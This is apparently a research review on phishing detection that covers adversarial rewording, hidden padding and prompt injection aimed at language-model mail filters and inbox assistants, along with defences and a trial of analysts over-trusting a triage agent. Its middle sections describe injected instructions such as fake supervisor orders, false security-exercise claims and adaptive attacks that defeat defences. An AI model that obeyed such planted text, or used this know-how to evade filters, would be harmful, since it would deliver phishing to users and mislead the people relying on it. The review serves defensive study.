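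The attackers had full access to the classifier and tried an average of between 73 and 1,108 versions of each email against the defended network. An outsider would rarely get so many answers, as the Proofpoint case suggests. But the test also favoured the defence, because the attack programs did not take the spelling corrector into account. An attacker who knew about it could look for misspellings that it changes to the wrong word, or use synonyms.

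All four attacks change characters, so they provide little evidence about how well classifiers detect correctly spelled paraphrases. The study's closest test used 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The defended network caught all 88 and the undefended one caught 86, but the defence reduced another classifier's detection rate from 93% to 47%. The researchers had also discarded more than 200 generated emails as unconvincing. The test included no legitimate emails written by a model, so a filter that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

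### How close model-written phishing comes to ordinary mail

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much vocabulary phishing emails share with legitimate ones. It gives rare words more weight and compares emails by cosine similarity, which is 0 if two emails have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Phishing emails written by language models were generally closer to legitimate mail than older phishing emails. The paper shows this in a plot without giving averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

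The researchers take this closeness as a sign that the emails are more likely to evade detection. But two emails can share most of their words and contain very different requests, so the measure needs support from a detection test. The researchers trained a small neural network on real mail, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% on real mail to 89.6% on generated mail.

By the paper's definitions, precision fell from 97.5% to 82.3%, while recall rose from 97.2% to 98.3%. The network would then have missed slightly less phishing, but its false-positive rate would have risen from about 2% to 18%, which would be a serious problem for a company whose staff write their emails with a chatbot.

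This reading is uncertain because the published figures imply that the class counted as phishing made up about 46% of the test mail, which is also the share of generated legitimate messages in the paper's data (6,242 of 13,692). If the researchers swapped the two classes when scoring, the network missed about 18% of the generated phishing. The fall in accuracy is the same either way.

Larger models also did worse on generated mail. Eskandarian and colleagues trained two language models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 mini, as phishing classifiers. Both misclassified less than 1% of real mail, but DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 7% of generated mail and Phi-4 mini 9%.

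### The same emails rewritten in different ways

Comparing real and generated mail cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the emails may also differ in subject, length or source. *SoK*, a systematic review of 56 studies of model-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, revised 2026), includes an experiment that avoids this problem. It gave the same ten detectors every version of 1,600 phishing messages rewritten by three methods. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, another let a language model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and similar details consistent, and the third followed fixed rules.

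Chen and colleagues scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for errors on both phishing and legitimate mail. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The results for five of the ten detectors follow.

| Detector | Synonym replacement | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
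| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| PiMRef | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Six of the ten detectors, including the two best, did worse on freely rewritten messages than on those altered by synonym replacement. ScamLLM's sharp drop in performance is less meaningful than it seems, because its developers designed it to screen requests to a language model, not finished emails. SpamAssassin did better on the freely rewritten messages, so no rewriting method is the hardest for every filter.

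The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed contained fewer explicit demands than those they caught. Wording about logins or accounts was 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages, and requests to submit information were 31 to 39 points less common. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors should look for the underlying request instead of its usual phrasing. That seems right, but some of the missed messages may have become too vague to persuade anyone to give up a password.

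Detection also depends on which language model writes the emails. When Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model, SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's emails, while a detector based on writing style caught 87.8%. Both detectors had a Matthews correlation coefficient of about 0.20 in that test, so the style-based detector probably also flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

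General-purpose models differ just as widely when they act as detectors, as Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in the *AgentPhishing* experiments.

### How realistic the tests are

An evasion test can exaggerate or understate the danger if its attackers, emails or filters differ too much from real ones.

| Study | What the attacker learns from the filter | Source of the mail | Sender information |
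|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu | Nothing | Spam and ham from different public collections | Very little |
| Lowd and Meek | Nothing, or verdicts on test messages | Hotmail users, with different users and later mail in the test | Included |
| Kulal and colleagues | Everything about the classifier | Phishing archives and one company's old mail | Left out |
| Eskandarian and colleagues | Nothing | Several collections, mixed and split at random | Left out |
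| Chen and colleagues | Nothing about the particular detector | Public datasets not known to have trained the detectors | Mostly left out |

The source of the mail is a weakness in Kulal and colleagues' study. All their legitimate emails came from Enron before 2003, and all their phishing emails were from 2005 or later. A classifier could do well by recognising emails about an energy company's business, and its false-positive rate at any other company might be much higher. Even with Enron mail in both training and testing, the network's F1 fell from 99.49% on phishing from the same years as its training data to 84.39% on later phishing, without any deliberate evasion. The 2005 experiment was better designed than some later ones in its choice of mail.

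None of the five studies tested whether the altered emails could still deceive people. Kulal and colleagues' attack programs edited the lists of words left after text cleaning rather than readable emails, producing text such as "account locked reactiavted prelly conntact". One of the programs, TextBugger, altered more than half the words on average.

An attacker cares about the number of victims, which depends on both delivery and persuasion. If 10% of a campaign's emails get past the filter and 10% of the people who receive them respond, there are 10 victims for every 1,000 emails sent. If misspellings raise delivery to 40% but cut the response rate to 2%, the number of victims falls to 8, although the evasion rate measured by a benchmark would quadruple.

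Fluent paraphrases should leave a phishing email more persuasive than misspellings do. Eskandarian and colleagues describe an 11-month study by Bethany and colleagues of about 9,000 staff at a large organisation, in which model-written phishing emails worked as well as human-written ones. Emails that used internal information got login details from 9.76% of recipients, compared with 0.21% for those that used only outside information. None of these emails had been reworded to evade a filter, so the study cannot show how much such rewording reduces an email's effectiveness. It does suggest that a lure's context matters a great deal, and a paraphrase can usually keep that context.

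A better test would be to send the original and reworded emails to comparable groups in a company's phishing exercise, then count how many emails were delivered and how many people responded. Chen and colleagues found that few studies measure clicks, disclosures or payments.

### Training on reworded phishing

In adversarial training, the defender rewords known phishing emails, labels the new versions as phishing and adds them to the training data. Kulal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Mehdi Gholampour and Verma in which adversarial training raised a language-model classifier's F1 from 86.2% to 91.7%. Eskandarian and colleagues trained their network on a mixture of real and generated mail, and it reached 97.0% accuracy on a similar mixture. But their simplest network, trained on generated mail alone, reached only 72% accuracy on real mail.

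The gain from mixed training may be smaller than it looks. The mixture contained twice as many emails as either set alone, and a random split may put an email in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set, so that the classifier is tested on a message it has almost seen before. A stricter test would keep all versions of an email in the same set and use one rewriting method or language model only for testing. SecureNet's poor results on DeepSeek's emails show that a filter trained on the output of five models might still fail on a sixth.

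Adversarial training can also increase false positives. If the defender trains the filter on phishing emails padded with ordinary business words, it may learn to treat those words as signs of phishing. The dictionary attack corrupted SpamBayes in the same way. In 2004, Wittel and Wu called for research into how retraining on padded spam affects false positives. Lowd and Meek found that retraining worked especially well when they duplicated the newest examples to give them more weight, but this would also give more weight to any poisoned messages among them. A defender can reduce the risk by adding legitimate emails with similar wording to the training data, including some written by language models, and by measuring false positives on recent company mail.

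### Evidence that rewording leaves alone

Paraphrasing an email does not change where its links lead. In Chen and colleagues' tests of free rewriting, the emails that the two best detectors missed contained direct instructions to visit a link or page about as often as those they caught. The link was often still there for a filter to check, even when the usual mentions of accounts and passwords were gone. Kulal and colleagues' filter could not have used the link, because it replaces every link with the same placeholder during cleaning.

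A sender can still change a link's destination, for example by routing it through a reputable marketing platform, as in the 2026 invisible-character campaign, but this takes more than a language model. PhishSigma++, which compares brands, links and sender domains, performed almost as well when its developers padded phishing emails with legitimate text. PiMRef, which also relies on facts such as the sender's identity, changed just as little in Chen and colleagues' tests, but its scores were close to guessing. The benchmark was mostly text and may have given PiMRef too little to check.

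The sender's history with the recipient is even harder to fake. A password request from an address that has never written to the recipient before is suspicious however it is worded. New customers and suppliers also have no history, so a filter should consider both the lack of history and what the message asks for before quarantining it.

These checks reduce the damage from rewording but don't eliminate it. Suppose a text classifier misses 10% of phishing emails, a check of links and senders misses 30%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 3%. If rewording raises the classifier's miss rate to 50%, the two together miss 15%, five times as many as before.

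The checks are weakest when an attacker hijacks a supplier's account and sends an email that contains no link and asks for payment to a new bank account. The sender's address and history are genuine, so the filter has to recognise the payment request, however politely the attacker words it. The company can also require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number they already have.

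## Hidden text and instructions aimed at language-model filters

If a phishing filter is a large language model, the sender can write instructions to it as well as reword the email to evade it. The filter's operator writes a prompt, for example asking the model to label an email as phishing or not, and the software adds the email to that prompt. The model receives everything as one sequence of text. It is trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates the operator's words from the sender's. Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls this an inherent risk of modern language models.

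Unlike a language-model filter, SpamBayes cannot follow instructions in an email. If an email contained an instruction to deliver it, SpamBayes would only look up a score for each word in the instruction.

### Padding, instructions and their targets

A language model that reads an email's source code also reads any text that formatting hides from the recipient. Attackers use hidden text to dilute the evidence of phishing with harmless content (padding) or to insert text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). An injection may target the filter or an inbox assistant, a program that summarises or acts on mail the filter has let through.

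| | What the hidden text contains | What the sender hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Padding for a filter | A newsletter, a story or other harmless text | The email looks more like legitimate mail |
| Injection for a filter | An instruction about the verdict | The filter labels the email safe |
| Injection for an assistant | An instruction about the summary or the next action | The assistant presents the email as genuine or urgent |

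Some security companies also call padding "indirect prompt injection", although it contains no instructions. The distinction matters for defence because a model that never follows instructions in an email could still be influenced by padding, such as hidden newsletter text. The model's task requires it to take the email's contents into account.

### Newsletters and part of a novel

In a post of 5 May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two phishing emails padded with hidden text. One was a fake renewal notice for cloud storage that hid text from a real Adidas newsletter. Bertiger and Wescott think the attacker chose a newsletter that had got past spam filters, hoping the phishing email would too. The other was a fake health insurance announcement that hid a passage from a romance novel. The passage is only a few hundred words long in the code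 that Sublime published, although IT Brew described it as a whole novel.

Sublime's system caught both emails. In the first, it detected brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Bertiger and Wescott think padding could change a verdict if the hidden text were rich enough and the other signs of phishing were weak enough, but Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". That is only weak evidence that padding fails, because a security company learns of a padded email that got through only if someone reports it or a later check finds it.

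Wescott had counted a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. Other companies have found far more padding. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing emails between April and July that offered gift cards or expiring reward points. Their hidden text included random stories and project notes. The senders hid this text in several ways at once, so that a filter that undid only one would still not expose it. Barracuda counted the emails it detected and does not estimate how many got past a filter.

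Padding is much older than language-model filters, so its presence does not prove that a sender was targeting one. Dalmiere and colleagues found hidden passages from transactional emails, news articles and Wikipedia in phishing emails from 2024. Language models have made padding easier, because a sender can generate a different story for every email.

There is little direct evidence of how padding affects language models. The security research group Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small model, the source code of a phishing email about an expiring Outlook password. The model correctly described the email as requesting an action. After the researchers added hidden text, it described the email as being about scheduling a meeting. Hidden text can therefore change how a model interprets an email, but the researchers tested only one email and did not ask the model whether it was phishing.

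### Instructions in real phishing emails

Explicit instructions seem to be much rarer than padding. Bertiger and Wescott, who count padding as prompt injection, wrote that explicit instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection Sublime saw. Apostol's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (August 2025) describes a fake password warning that may contain a hidden prompt for automated security tools. In 2026, Microsoft searched email for hidden instructions and mainly found senders using invisible characters to split words.

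Sublime published a clearer case in June. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes an email with a fake shared document, followed by a long blank space and a block of text written as if by an AI system. The text imitated information about a user's open browser tabs. Scholten and Filar believe it was meant to distract a security scanner from the phishing link. This is plausible, but the text contains no request for a verdict, and information about browser tabs would be more relevant to a browser's assistant. Sublime's system flagged the email based on signs that included a link redirecting from a Google address to a malicious one, an unrelated email thread, and a sender with no previous contact with the company.

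The campaign that Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026 targeted inbox assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample email that looked like internal correspondence. It carried a password-protected attachment, which security tools have trouble scanning, and gave the password in the message. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant obeying the instructions.

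These instructions did not have to influence the filter, because other features of the email helped it get through, including a public-sector domain and a trusted spam score. A filter can therefore be unaffected by every instruction aimed at it and still deliver an email that manipulates the assistant. ReversingLabs reports that in a laboratory test of an assistant without safeguards, researchers at the security company Forcepoint used hidden text to change its summary without any sign of tampering that a reader could notice.

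A manipulated assistant can also do more damage than a manipulated filter if it has permission to act. Microsoft says the possible results include leaked data and phishing links sent to colleagues in the user's name. A filter can help protect an assistant by looking for instructions aimed at other systems.

### Six types of instruction, three models

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (December 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 against instructions aimed at the classifier. Each model had to label emails as phishing or safe, working from fixed instructions and unable to check the sender's identity. The simulated attacker could write any email text but could not use malicious attachments, attack the network or take over an account.

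They first added an instruction that replaced the model's task to 1,000 phishing emails. For a second test, they took phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o reword them in professional language, which left 189 usable emails. They then added six types of instruction to each, making 1,134 versions. Besides replacing the task, the instructions claimed that:

- the email belonged to a genuine business transaction
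- a supervisor had ordered the verdict
- the email was certainly legitimate
- earlier signs of phishing were false alarms
- security systems had verified the source

The table gives the share of phishing emails that each model labelled safe.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails with the task replaced | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Reworded emails, no instruction | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
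| Reworded emails with an instruction, all six types | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The last row suggests that the instructions made phishing easier for Claude and GPT-4o to detect, although the researchers present it as evidence of vulnerability. Claude missed 24 of the 189 reworded emails. If the instructions had made no difference, it would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 versions containing them, but it missed 33. GPT-4o missed 13 instead of about 48. A likely reason is that ordinary emails do not discuss how a filter should classify them, so the instruction was itself a sign of phishing. Only Grok-3 did worse, missing 18 versions after catching every reworded email. The researchers do not report separate results for the six types.

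The first row is harder to interpret because the study does not report how many of the same 1,000 emails each model missed without the instruction. Those emails came from a balanced collection on which the models' overall error rates were 5%, 6% and 12%. In a smaller test with a detailed prompt, most of Grok-3's errors were false positives, which suggests that the instruction caused many of its misses in the first row. But with a shorter prompt, Grok-3 missed 35% of the phishing emails even without the instruction.

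The researchers also translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The models still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in each language, but they flagged more legitimate mail. Claude's average false-positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to 24.1%, GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but in its results no instruction or rewording succeeded more than 13% of the time.

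### More varied attacks on newer models

Instructions worked much better in an experiment with phishing websites. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, gave four models each page's address, source code and screenshot. They added injections to 25 real phishing pages that all four models had recognised as phishing, using three techniques and three hiding places. They compared a simple prompt with a defence that marked the page's content as untrusted, looked up the impersonated brand's real domains and checked the format of the answer. They measured false positives on 250 ordinary websites.

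| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, simple prompt | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Successful attacks, full defence | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| False positives, simple prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| False positives, full defence | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

On a larger set of 2,000 artificial pages, the defence reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 from 39.9% to 0.3%. The rate with the defence was about 30 times as high on real pages, so tests on artificial pages can make a defence look better than it is.

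Koide and colleagues' success rates are higher partly because they counted any answer other than "phishing" as a success, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. The December 2025 study excluded answers that could not be parsed as one of the two labels. If a filter quarantined every message without a valid answer, some of the attacks that Koide and colleagues counted as successes would fail.

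The attacks were also more varied. The most effective technique on the artificial pages was to present the page as something harmless, such as a university's security training. With the simple prompt, this succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Such a claim is false evidence and need not contain any instruction, so it may mislead even a model that ignores every command in the page.

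### Removing concealed text

Cisco Talos recommends removing hidden text before any classifier reads the email, which would keep both padding and hidden instructions from reaching the model. On Koide and colleagues' artificial pages, injections in metadata, code comments and invisible elements generally worked better than those a browser displays, so removing the concealed parts should stop many of the most effective attacks. Neither group measured how much removal alone would help.

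Some legitimate emails also hide content because they contain separate layouts for phones and computers, and many marketing emails contain invisible tracking images. Hidden content alone therefore doesn't justify quarantine, although Talos found it much more often in spam. As with invisible characters, a filter can count the hidden text before removing it from the copy it classifies. Hossary and Tomasin avoid most hidden text by reading a picture of the message.

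Neither method removes visible text that people are unlikely to read. The published code of the June campaign put the imitation browser data in small grey type below the blank space. A rule that removed only invisible text would probably have kept it. Koide and colleagues also found that models with better vision were more likely to read faint text in a screenshot.

Another approach is to remove instructions whether or not they are visible. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a second language model to clean the text before the main model reads it. It reports that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded when people wrote instructions meant to fool the cleaning model as well. This approach does not target harmless padding, which contains no instructions.

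### Marking the email as data

Microsoft's Spotlighting method marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. It can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character between words, or convert the text into a simple code that the model can read. In the prompt, the operator tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

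Spotlighting works well against fixed attacks but badly against an attacker who can keep adjusting them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks refined by an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem with several other defences tested on a small model, where the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

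Someone attacking a mail filter usually gets less feedback than these tests allowed. In Microsoft's public challenge against a simulated email assistant, more than 800 participants submitted over 370,000 prompts. They received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failure (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). But if an attacker can buy the same filter or use the same model, the adaptive results are the better guide.

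The challenge organisers also used classifiers to detect injections and adjusted them to keep false positives below 5%. For the company in the first section, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 5,000 false alarms among 99,500 legitimate messages. Such a detector could contribute to a score, but it should not quarantine mail on its own.

*LTBD* (October 2026) trains a model to recognise special boundary markers. Forging the markers gave an attacker almost no advantage over an ordinary injection. But the researchers tested five kinds of forgery that they had also used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind.

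Even with perfect marking, an email can still contain false evidence. If it claims to be a security exercise, for example, the model has to judge whether that is true. Koide and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to ignore such claims, which seems sensible because a company can keep its own record of genuine exercises.

### Restricting the answer

An operator can require the model to return only a label in a fixed format, and can reject any other output. This stops an email from making the filter produce long text or an answer that other software cannot read. It does not stop a wrong verdict, because "safe" is a valid answer for any email. Koide and colleagues asked models to answer yes or no to whether a page requested login details. In 40 trials per model, injections succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5 and 25% against Llama 4.

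*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that supports the same conclusion, compared injections that sought a fixed outcome with injections that sought a false answer resembling a correct one. With three attempts per task, the second type succeeded more often against all seven models, by 9 to 36 percentage points on language tasks. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, followed 3.2% of the first type and 36.7% of the second. The tasks did not include mail filtering, but a false "safe" verdict also looks like a normal answer. A model's resistance to instructions to abandon its task is therefore poor evidence that its verdicts are secure.

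### Checks outside the message body

Hidden text, like rewording, cannot change a domain's age or the sender's history with the company, but attackers can more easily satisfy other checks outside the body. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email agents on artificial emails without injections. When prompts told the models to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain, they caught up to 93.7% of phishing, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Recall with these prompts fell by up to half when the attacker used the same domain for both. The models had followed their instructions correctly, but the attacker controlled both of the domains they compared.

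Litvak suggests adding the domain's age, lists of known threats and a test of the link in an isolated environment. The study did not measure how much these would help.

The effect of an injection also depends on how the filter combines the model's label with the results of other checks. Suppose a company receives 500 phishing emails, other checks flag 350 of them, and injections lead the model to label 40% of all 500 safe. If the model's label alone decides what gets through, the filter delivers 200. If the model can add a warning but cannot cancel one from another check, and its errors are independent of theirs, the filter delivers 60, but the model can no longer release legitimate mail that the other checks have flagged by mistake.

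## A trial of analysts working with an AI triage agent

When an email misleads a language model, a person who checks the model's verdict may still catch the mistake. For emails that employees report as suspicious, a company can have a triage agent judge each report first and an analyst make the final decision. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published in October 2025, analysts with an agent found phishing much faster than analysts without one. But when the agent wrongly labelled a phishing email harmless, they were far more likely to miss it.

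### Three groups and two planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own agent before its general release. Microsoft recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious, using screenshots, source code and lists of links.

The 52 analysts in the control group saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the emails the agent had flagged as malicious first, and saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email. Microsoft told them that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 59 in the "Blind" group had their queue sorted the same way but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted it.

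The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of the 93 malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would respond. To create a false negative, Bono reversed the verdict on a phishing email and attached an explanation suited to a harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 email got the explanation for a real one.

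Each queue contained one phishing email that the agent had supposedly labeled harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly labeled malicious. The other 23 verdicts were correct, four of them on phishing emails. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples.

### Where the gains came from

In the trial's headline results, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, and their F1 rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93 emails, and that the company closes without human review every report the agent labels harmless, which Bono calls "resolve-benign". The analysts reviewed all 25 emails, but Bono calculated the results as if they had seen only the flagged ones.

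Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst who reads just those has about an eighth as many emails to review. If phishing made up 20% of reports and the agent had a precision and recall of 80%, the analysts would find 3.1 times as many phishing emails per minute.

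The rise in F1 also depends on automatic closing. Analysts without the agent had a precision of only 42%, because they flagged many harmless emails. They may have flagged emails too readily because the trial awarded four points for recognising a phishing email and one for a harmless email, and paid more to analysts who ranked highly on speed and accuracy. Automatic closing prevents analysts from flagging the harmless emails that the agent dismisses, so with a perfect agent, precision has to be 100%.

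When the agent had 80% precision and recall, F1 still rose by 48%, but average recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concludes that the gains in speed did not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the trial's questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of manual review, and the estimate falls just outside that range. The published significance level is also compatible with a true effect between a loss of about 15 points and a gain of about 8.

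### Which mistakes the analysts accepted

Bono compared how the Aware and control groups judged the same kinds of email. The table converts the results into error rates.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly called malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
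| Phishing, wrongly called not malicious | 46% | 17% |

Each analyst saw one email of the last kind, so the figures correspond to 26 of the 56 analysts with the agent and 9 of the 52 without it. This is clear evidence of over-trust, since most analysts could recognise these emails when they were not shown an incorrect verdict.

The analysts were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not simply rubber-stamping the agent's warnings. The extra time supports this, but the error rates are weak evidence because each analyst saw only one false alarm. The true difference in error rates could plausibly range from 13 percentage points lower with the agent to 24 points higher.

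The paper's table of times mixes units. It gives the Aware group's times as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". The first two must be minutes per email and the third minutes per queue, since five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes.

Seeing the verdicts also prevented about four false alarms per analyst on the 19 harmless emails that the agent judged correctly. The one wrong "not malicious" verdict added an average of 0.29 missed phishing emails per analyst. By this calculation, showing analysts the agent's "not malicious" verdicts does more good than harm only if a missed phishing email is less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Many companies would probably consider it more harmful than that.

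### Closing reports without human review

Microsoft's product automatically closes reports that the agent classifies as harmless. Bono argues that having analysts review these reports would take a lot of time and add little protection, because analysts who see the agent's verdict tend to agree with it. Bono concludes that automatic closing "strikes an optimal balance between productivity and protection".

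The next table uses the error rates above to test this argument. Its figures are calculated and are not results of the trial. It shows how many of 100 phishing emails the company would catch if the agent missed 20 of them, and how many it would catch if an attacker sent only emails that the agent misses.

| Review method | Agent misses 20 of 100 | Agent misses all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic closing, with analysts reviewing only flagged emails | 70 | 0 |
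| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 81 | 54 |
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 82 | 83 |

In the first case, analysts who saw the verdicts would overrule the agent on about 11 of the 20 phishing emails it had wrongly marked "not malicious". They agree with the agent too often, but they still add a fair amount of protection.

Bono's point about time is stronger. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 120 of them phishing, and its agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. Automatic closing would remove 880 reports, including 24 phishing emails. At the trial's rates, analysts who could see the agent's verdicts would need about 26 hours to review those 880 reports. They would find 13 more phishing emails and raise about 120 false alarms. That is about two hours for each phishing email found, and a busy team might reasonably spend that time on something else.

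This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are a random sample of phishing. An attacker who can buy the same product could test versions of an email until the agent calls one harmless, then send only that one. In the *AgentPhishing* experiments, such tuning worked well against some agents. Automatic closing would catch none of the emails that fool the agent, while assisted analysts would catch 54% and unassisted analysts 83%. Nobody reviews the closed reports, so the company might not discover the mistake, and the attacker could keep using the same email.

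The case for automatic closing gets stronger as agents become more accurate on ordinary reports. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised 96% of 50 real attacks in a test of network alerts and dismissed all 50 false alarms. If a phishing agent had a recall of 96%, assisted review would recover only about two more phishing emails per 100. But the agent could still miss every copy of an email that an attacker had tested against it.

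A company could also require stronger evidence before the agent closes a report. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an alert-triage system in which one model classifies an alert, another challenges the classification and a third decides. The third model is instructed that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert. It may dismiss an alert only if the evidence provides a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert contains no sign of an attack. The second condition seems too lenient for phishing, because a polite payment request from a hijacked supplier account may contain no obvious sign of an attack.

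Adding more models gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that shared so many errors that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. An email that fools the agent may therefore fool its AI reviewer too.

### Planted errors and real ones

The trial's exact error rates may not hold in practice. Microsoft was testing its own product. The planted false negatives came from only ten phishing emails, so one or two unusual ones could have had a large effect. The analysts were also outsiders, who could not know Microsoft's suppliers and usual correspondents the way an in-house analyst might.

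More importantly, the agent had originally recognised all of the phishing emails used for the planted errors, so the errors were not adversarial. An email that fools the agent may also be harder for people to recognise, and the agent's explanation would be written for that email instead of borrowed from another. Both differences would probably make analysts miss more phishing. But an attacker who concentrates on misleading the agent, for example with hidden text, may leave signs that a person can easily see.

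The share of phishing was 20% in the trial but less than 3% among the 880 closed reports in the example. People searching for something rare tend to miss more of it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this effect has been found in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Analysts working through closed reports might therefore find less of the phishing than the trial's figures suggest.

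### Other experiments on automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish two resulting errors, following incorrect advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. A wrong "not malicious" verdict makes both errors more likely, because the agent fails to flag the email and also gives the analyst a reason to dismiss it.

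Over-trust was even stronger in an experiment with text messages than in Microsoft's trial. In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked 50 members of the public to judge messages before and after reading an AI's explanation. On ten messages that the AI judged correctly, participants' accuracy rose from 71% to 94%. The experiment included only one phishing message that the AI called legitimate. At first, 24 participants recognised it as phishing, but 18 of them changed their minds after reading the explanation.

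*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 489 people. It found that email-specific advice helped more than generic advice, but that inaccuracies in the email-specific advice could reduce detection.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied how the wording of advice affects people. They had 34 non-experts judge six emails each, three alone and three with a small language model. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded definite, with odds almost five times as high in the study's regression.

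However, participants abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one in only three cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in eight, so under-reliance was the more common problem. In 14 cases, they corrected a mistake with the model's help. The model's errors were mostly false alarms, though, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when an AI labels a phishing email safe.

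*The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the Microsoft result. The researchers divided 295 people into a group with a chatbot and a group without one, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Almost everyone correctly judged a spam job offer that the chatbot's model had labelled legitimate in advance, including 96.8% of those with the chatbot.

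This is weaker evidence against over-trust than it looks. The job offer was obvious spam, and the researchers counted a response as correct if a participant chose at least one correct label from several. Also, 88.6% of participants said they agreed with the chatbot about this email. Participants who recognised it as spam are unlikely to have agreed that it was legitimate, so the chatbot may have given many of them a different answer from the one in the earlier test.

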